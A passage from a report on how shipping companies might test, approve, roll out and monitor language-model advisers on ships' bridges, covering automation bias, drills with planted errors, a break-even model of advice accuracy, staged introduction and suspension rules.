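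The trial also found that the model anchored on the clinician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the model had seen them first, but only 3 percent when it had not. An officer should therefore settle on a plan before consulting the adviser, but not show the adviser that plan.

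Deciding first has another advantage that doesn't depend on these results. If the officer records an intended action before seeing the advice, the company can later see when the advice changed that decision. Without the record, nobody can tell whether an officer agreed with the adviser or merely obeyed it. On watch, pressing one button, for port, starboard, slow down or hold course, would be enough, and the software could store the choice without passing it to the language model. The officer should be able to skip this step in an emergency.

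### Drills with planted errors

*A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, an opinion piece by Tsipursky (20 November 2026), proposes an exercise in which an AI watchkeeping tool gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then supplies an observation that conflicts with it. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding what to believe. The instructor checks whether the trainee can state the summary's claims, which observations would confirm or contradict them, what remains unknown, and when to call someone with more authority.

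Tsipursky presents the exercise as hypothetical and reports no test of it, but the Newcastle simulator study gives it some indirect support. Before the watch, half the participants saw a five-minute video about situation awareness, complacency and automation bias (the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without question). The other half saw a video of the same length about autopilots, ECDIS and radar. The first group was better at noticing and diagnosing the compass fault, and outperformed even the experienced officers in the second. The first group's workload was no higher.

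This is encouraging for such an easy measure. But the exercise began soon after the video warned participants that automation can mislead them, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through a month at sea. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

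A drill lets the officer experience an error instead of just hearing about one in a lecture. An instructor could recreate the Royal Majesty's grounding by feeding the adviser a false position and having the look-out report a light that shouldn't be visible from there. Instructors should introduce such errors only in a simulator, never on a real watch.

Most of the advice in the drill should be right. If every exercise contains an error, officers will learn to pass by rejecting the advice, and they will do the same at sea. They should not know beforehand which recommendations are false. The instructor should count how often officers drop a good plan for bad advice and how often they stick to a bad plan despite good advice. Both counts are needed because an officer who rejects everything would score perfectly on the first and badly on the second.

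### Warnings, silence and watches without the adviser

A warning attached to each recommendation is the remedy with the most direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw a coloured traffic light and a score for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians did 7.6 percentage points better than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

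The physicians received the test result and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. It does suggest that a rating can be useful if it responds to errors in the particular case. The percentages shown to students steering a simulated ship stayed within a narrow range and made no difference. On a bridge, three language models that read the same false AIS position could all rate the advice green. The colour would be more reliable if it also depended on whether radar and AIS agree.

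Another option is to keep the adviser silent in routine traffic, so that officers still judge ordinary encounters themselves and have fewer recommendations to accept without thinking. How this would affect officers who use written advice is unknown, and the Royal Majesty case is a reason not to rely on this approach. The ship's officers assumed the GPS was working because no alarm sounded. Officers could likewise assume there is no danger because the adviser is silent, when it may have lost its data or missed a ship.

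Even when it is giving no advice, the adviser should show the source and age of its data. That may not be enough, since the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver showed "DR", for dead reckoning, for more than a day without the officers noticing. The NTSB recommended that critical alarms continue until somebody silences them, and the adviser should sound such an alarm when its data fails.

A second drawback of keeping the adviser silent in routine traffic is that officers would see its text only in difficult encounters, when they have least time to check it and when, judging by CORALL's results with three target ships, it is more likely to be wrong. They would also have had little chance to learn in easier conditions how it tends to behave. A compromise would be to let officers ask for advice at any time but show it unasked only when they may have missed a danger.

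Officers can keep in practice by regularly standing watches without the adviser. The ferry crews' own accounts support this, as do aviation guidelines, cited by Veitch and colleagues, that recommend pilots regularly fly by hand. Neither source shows how often an officer would need to practise judging traffic. A company could test officers in a simulator without the adviser before installing it and every few months afterwards. It could start with one watch in four without the adviser and adjust this based on the tests. If officers' unaided decisions get worse, they need more of these watches.

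Watches without the adviser should include some busy traffic, because an officer who works unaided only on an empty ocean gets very little practice. The company gives up whatever protection the adviser would have provided, so a second qualified officer could be on the bridge for the more demanding watches. The practice would also prepare officers for times when the connection fails or they have to switch the adviser off because they suspect false satellite positions.

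## Deciding whether to allow the advice, and when to stop

A shipping company that has tested an adviser and trained its officers still has to decide whether to let them use it. It cannot base that decision on an accuracy figure alone, because the effect of the advice also depends on how good the officers already are and what they do when they disagree with it.

### A simple model of the break-even point

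This model is illustrative, and its inputs are not measurements. Suppose an officer working alone chooses an acceptable manoeuvre with probability q, and the advice is acceptable with probability a, independently of the officer. The advice can change the result only when one of them is right and the other is wrong. A wrong officer who receives right advice adopts it with probability s. A right officer who receives wrong advice adopts it with probability m. The share of right decisions then changes by

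gain = (1 − q)·a·s − q·(1 − a)·m

The gain is positive only if a is greater than

qm / (qm + (1 − q)s)

The table gives this break-even accuracy for s = 0.5, with the gain or loss in percentage points at two levels of accuracy:

| Officer right alone (q) | Right officer misled (m) | Break-even accuracy | Gain at 85% accuracy | Gain at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 79% | +0.70 | +1.90 |
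| 95% | 30% | 92% | −2.15 | +0.95 |
| 99% | 10% | 95% | −1.06 | −0.02 |
| 99% | 30% | 98% | −4.03 | −1.01 |

In 10,000 encounters, the officer in the first row would get 500 wrong alone. Advice that is 85 percent accurate is right in 425 of these, and the officer adopts it in about 213. But the advice is also wrong in 1,425 of the 9,500 encounters that the officer would have handled correctly, and the officer follows it in about 143. The net result is 70 more right decisions. In the second row, the officer follows the wrong advice about 428 times, so there are 215 fewer right decisions. The adviser is equally accurate in both rows. (CORALL also made 85 percent of its decisions correctly in the encounter with three target ships.)

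*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and gives measured values for s and m. It draws on more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. People who disagreed with an AI system adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when the system was right, and gave up their own right answer 20 percent of the time when the system was wrong. With these values, an officer who is right 95 percent of the time would need advice that is at least 92 percent accurate, and one who is right 99 percent of the time would need 98 percent.

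The dermatology study in the previous section shows how much the user's own skill matters. Its physicians were right 71 percent of the time without advice (q), with an s of 64 percent and an m of 35 percent. The formula gives a break-even accuracy of 57 percent, and the system they consulted was right in 87.5 percent of decisions, so it helped them. An officer with the same s and m but a q of 95 percent would have lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy by consulting an equally accurate adviser.

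### Relaxing the assumptions

The model treats the officer's and the adviser's errors as independent, but the same false AIS position can mislead both. In the first row of the table, where accuracy is 85 percent, both would be wrong in 0.75 percent of encounters if their errors were independent. If half of the officer's errors occurred when the advice was also wrong, both would be wrong in 2.5 percent of encounters, and the gain of 0.70 points would fall to zero because the advice would confirm many of the errors it was supposed to catch.

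*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people overlook such shared evidence. For example, an officer who sees a ship's AIS symbol and then reads advice based on the same AIS message may count one observation as two. In the paper's theoretical model, the benefit of advice is the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus the loss from using it badly. When the person already knows a moderate share of the AI system's information, a weak system makes decisions worse and only a much better one helps. When the person already knows a large share, consulting the system is never the best arrangement.

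Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI system improves, as long as it draws on the same sources. A newer language model connected to the same AIS receiver would therefore not solve the problem. Giving the adviser information the officer no longer has in mind, such as an old radio warning, would help more.

Their model also supports an argument for autonomous control. If AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it, the AI system alone eventually does better than a person who consults it. For the officer in the first row, this happens once the advice is more than 97.2 percent accurate. The argument is sound within the model, but applying it requires an accuracy figure measured at sea, including cases with faulty sensors and unlisted hazards, and nobody has published one for a language model.

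Errors also differ in severity. An unnecessary turn may delay the ship by a few minutes, while a turn towards another ship may cause a collision. If the errors that the advice causes are on average k times as harmful as those it prevents, m in the break-even formula becomes km. For the first row, the required accuracy rises from 79 percent to 88 percent if k is 2, and to 95 percent if k is 5. The required accuracy falls if the officer's own errors are more serious.

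m also changes, because officers who get good advice tend to check it less. In the first row, raising accuracy from 85 to 95 percent increases the gain from 0.70 to 1.90 points if m stays at 10 percent. If m rises to 40 percent, the gain is only 0.48 points, which is less than the less accurate adviser provided.

Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement in which nobody has to judge the advice. The person and the AI system decide separately. If they agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In simulations using the existing data, this did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but the second person had to decide in roughly 20 to 49 percent of cases.

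On a ship, the second person would usually be the master. With q at 95 percent and a at 85 percent, the officer and the adviser would disagree in 18.5 percent of encounters if there were only two possible actions. Calling the master that often at night would be hard to sustain, but consulting a second qualified officer already on the bridge would be more practical. The expected benefit also depends on the second person not making the same mistakes. In the ten datasets, the second person rejected wrong AI answers in only 47 percent of disagreements, which suggests that cases hard for the AI systems were often hard for people too.

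### Service experience with AI on the bridge

A company might hope to take its figures from ships that already use AI on watch. "AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill" (*The Maritime Executive*, September 2026) describes how the container-ship owner Seaspan extended Orca AI, a watchkeeping aid, from limited trials to 100 ships. Managers used the system's data on arrivals and departures to analyse how the ships had manoeuvred and to give their captains feedback. They also singled out captains who had done exceptionally well, and discussed risky patterns with local pilots.

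The article reports immediate safety improvements but gives no figures. Its main source is Torsten Pedersen, who led the technology's introduction at Seaspan and strongly supports it. The improvements he describes followed feedback from managers ashore, so what the system displayed to officers on watch may have contributed little to them.

Reiner (2026), in *AI at Sea*, reports on a study by Orca AI itself that covered 139 ships and more than 10.8 million nautical miles. Serious close encounters fell by 52 percent between an early adaptation period and months 10 to 12. Reiner mentions no comparison with ships without the system. Crews may have improved because managers were watching them, or traffic and weather may have been easier in the later months. The article also doesn't say how many close encounters there were or how Orca AI defined a serious one.

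Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, tested Orca AI separately on an 828-mile voyage in the Mediterranean. The system found 98.6 percent of the real objects, and 94 percent of the objects it reported were real. If the 739 targets in the test were all real, it missed about 10 and reported about 47 that did not exist. This evidence is more independent, but it concerns detecting ships, which is easier than recommending what to do about them.

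The newest product, Drishtipatha, is closer to an adviser. It uses radar to assess collision risk, sounds alarms and advises how to avoid other ships, while the crew keeps the helm. It is initially for workboats and yachts. This description comes from the Indian manufacturer, Accurate Industrial Controls, in The Maritime Executive's *Accurate Launches 'Wheelhouse Co-Navigator' to Test Autonomy from Bridge* (2026), dated 2 December.

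The manufacturer states that Drishtipatha's advice complies with the COLREGs. It also mentions a statement of compliance from the Indian Register of Shipping, but that document covers the autonomy software on which Drishtipatha is based, and the manufacturer calls Drishtipatha a distinct product. The announcement contains no test results for the advice and no experience from ships in service, so a buyer should ask for test results.

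None of these accounts says that the system uses a language model. Reiner describes Orca AI as computer vision and adds that hard evidence is still scarce for generative AI at sea, which includes language models. So even if Orca AI caused all of the 52 percent, that is not evidence that written recommendations are safe. There appear to be no published service results for such recommendations, so a company that wants to use them has to collect its own.

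### What the company has to measure

The company needs values for q, a, s and m from its own officers, ships and waters. It also needs to know how often the officer and the adviser are both wrong on the same decision, how serious the errors are, and how long the advice takes to check. Reviewers can judge which decisions were right by using the minimum passing distance and blind marking from the earlier tests.

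The plan that the officer records before seeing the advice allows the company to calculate s and m. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements into four outcomes:

| First plan | Advice | Officer keeps the plan | Officer adopts the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

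The share of over-reliance in the first row is m, and the share of correct AI reliance in the second is s.

The same record gives the switching rate, the share of decisions that officers change after reading the advice. According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the data measure this rate directly if they show whether people revised their tentative answers. Because measuring it requires no judgement about who was right, the rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread. At 85 percent accuracy, officers in the first row of the break-even table change 3.6 percent of their decisions and gain from the advice, while those in the second row change 6.4 percent and lose from it. A supplier could present the 6.4 percent as proof that officers find the adviser useful.

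About 500 judged encounters are enough to measure a q of 95 percent to within 2 percentage points. The other two numbers, s and m, take longer. With the same officers and 85 percent accuracy, the officer is wrong and the advice right in only about 4 percent of encounters. Measuring s to within 10 points requires nearly 100 such cases, or more than 2,000 encounters. It is quicker to measure them both in a simulator, where an instructor can choose difficult encounters and plant errors, and then check at sea whether the log looks similar.

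The company should allow for the uncertainty in all four numbers. Suppose it measures q and a at 95 percent, s at 50 percent and m at 10 percent, for an expected gain of 1.90 points. With samples of the sizes just described, q could plausibly be 97 percent, a 93 percent, s 40 percent and m 17 percent, which would reduce the gain to about zero. If the gain stays positive even with all four numbers at their unfavourable values, the company has a good case for approval. This is a strict test, because all four are unlikely to be that unfavourable at once. The company should repeat the calculation for each type of encounter.

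### Who signs

The MASS Code, the voluntary code for autonomous ships, probably doesn't cover an adviser of this kind, but its approval process is a useful template. IMO sets out five steps: a preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The company and the authorities agree on the evaluation criteria, and the system must meet the safety standard expected of a conventional ship. The authorities can issue a provisional certificate that limits trials to a stated period and area.

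The company could divide the work of approving written advice among five parties. The supplier would certify which versions of the language model, prompt and other software it tested. A classification society would review the tests and confirm that the same versions are on the ship. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, would decide which rules apply and whether to attach conditions. The company would sign for its own measurements, the permitted waters and traffic, and its officers' training. The master would sign the ship's standing orders, and could switch the adviser off or narrow the company's limits, but not widen them.

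A study that began in June 2026 divides its work similarly, though it concerns a bridge that would be unmanned in quiet parts of the open ocean. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, the shipowner Polaris will use data from its own ore carrier, including crew response times, to decide when people must be on the bridge. The technology company Avikus will set the technical requirements, and the classification society ABS will assess safety and compliance. The study has no results yet. Avikus's navigation support system has type approval from DNV, another classification society, but type approval doesn't give a company its own values for s and m.

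The trial period for the MASS Code may provide more guidance, but IMO's safety committee ran out of time to discuss a framework for it in May 2026 and invited proposals for its December meeting. Several delegations also thought the planned dates for a mandatory code were unrealistic and suggested moving its entry into force from 2032 to 2036. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the trial period is complete. A company that wants to use an adviser soon should not count on the trial period to provide its criteria.

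### From silent running to open water

The company can introduce the adviser in stages, each of which exposes the ship to a little more risk:

| Stage | Who sees the advice | What the company learns | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Officers in training | s, m and the time a check takes | Positive gain even with unfavourable values |
| Silent running at sea | Nobody on watch | q, a and shared errors in real traffic | Accuracy at sea matches the tests |
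| Review after the watch | Officers, once the encounter is over | Whether they can recognise the adviser's typical errors | Officers find most of the wrong recommendations |
| Open water, clear weather, one or two targets, ample time | The officer of the watch, with a second qualified officer present | Whether behaviour at sea matches the simulator | No suspension, and m no higher than in the simulator |
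| One added condition at a time, such as darkness or a third target | The officer of the watch | The gain under that condition | A separate decision for each condition |

Silent running is the most useful stage for its cost. The adviser receives live data but only writes its recommendations to a log, so it can't mislead anyone. The live data will also include faults the simulator left out, such as a radar tracker swapping two targets. The company should end this stage after a set number of encounters, including enough difficult ones, rather than a set number of weeks.

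Officers should first see the advice in open water, where they have time to correct an error, but this is also where they need advice least. If q is 99 percent there, the break-even accuracy in the earlier table is between 95 and 98 percent, and even near-perfect advice could add less than one percentage point. This stage can therefore reveal harm much more easily than benefit. If the adviser helps anywhere, it will probably be in traffic where officers make more mistakes, and the company should not extend its use to such traffic merely because nothing went wrong in open water.

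The company could also choose at random which ships receive the adviser first. The remaining ships would then provide the comparison that Reiner's account of the Orca AI study lacks. If both groups cover similar routes and distances, 40 near misses without the adviser and 20 with it would be fairly strong evidence of a benefit, but a difference between four and two could be due to chance.

### Logs and retests

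For each encounter, the log should contain the measurements with their sources and times, the exact text sent to the language model, the versions of all software, the advice and the time it appeared. It should also contain the officer's first plan, the action taken and the actual passing distance. Encounters in which the adviser gave no advice should be included, because otherwise the company cannot find out which ships the adviser missed.

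For autonomous functions, IMO recommends keeping such data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and making them available to accident investigators. Thirty days is too short to reveal a gradual change in how officers use advice, so a year would be more suitable. The company should keep the records from silent running for as long as the adviser is in use. Officers also need to know that the log will not be used to punish them, because an officer who fears blame may enter a first plan only after seeing the advice.

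Reviewers should regularly count near misses and rejected advice. A fall in rejections may mean that the advice has improved or that officers have stopped checking it. Tsipursky similarly argues that officers using AI watchkeeping tools may become quicker at checking evidence or may only learn to recognise the tools' conclusions, and that routine voyages offer few chances to find out which. To tell the difference, reviewers should judge a random sample of the accepted advice as well as everything the officers rejected. If officers accepted several wrong recommendations in the sample, a low rejection rate is a sign that they aren't checking the advice carefully enough.

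The supplier must still repeat the tests after any change once the adviser is in use, and this rule should also cover changes to the ship's sensors. The MASS Code similarly provides for an additional survey after major software changes, including updates that may affect a system's stability. If the language model runs on a supplier's servers, the contract should forbid the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

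The new version should run on the same encounters as the old one, and reviewers should examine every answer that has changed. Two versions can both be 95 percent accurate and make different errors. Officers who have learned where the old version fails would then look for mistakes in the wrong places, so m could rise while a stayed the same. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, which showed that people can perform worse after an update makes their AI system more accurate, because they rely on it too much. After passing the retest, the new version should go through a short period of silent running before officers see its advice.

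### Events that suspend use

The company should write down its reasons for stopping before it starts, when nobody yet has a success to defend. Some events justify suspension on their own:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The adviser displays a basic error that a software check should have blocked, such as the wrong side | Suspend that version on every ship until the supplier finds the cause |
| An officer follows wrong advice and passes closer than the agreed minimum | Suspend use on that ship and search the fleet's logs for the same error |
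| The crew suspects false satellite positions | Switch the adviser off until they have confirmed the ship's position independently |
| The software version differs from the approved one, or the log stops recording | Switch the adviser off until the company has corrected the fault |

The master and the officer of the watch can act on any of these immediately. Restarting after either of the first two should require the company's signature, and also the classification society's if the software has changed.

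Even an approved adviser will make some ordinary errors, so the company needs to limit how many it will accept. Suppose the tests led the company to expect 5 wrong recommendations in 100, and it decides to return to silent running if reviewers find 10 or more in a random batch of 100. If the true error rate is still 5 percent, only about 3 percent of batches will reach that limit by chance. If the rate has risen to 15 percent, about 94 percent of batches will reach it. If the rate has doubled to 10 percent, only 55 percent will, so the company also needs to add up the results of successive batches.

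An adviser can also do harm without any such event, if officers lose some of their ability to decide unaided. The break-even model would then make the advice look better. Suppose q falls from 95 to 93 percent after a year of use, with a at 85 percent, s at 50 percent and m at 10 percent. Comparing decisions with and without the adviser would then show a gain of 1.6 points, more than twice the original 0.7. But the officers would be right only 94.6 percent of the time with the adviser, compared with 95 percent without it a year earlier. The company should therefore compare its officers' results using the adviser with the q it measured before they first saw the advice, and withdraw the adviser if those results are lower.
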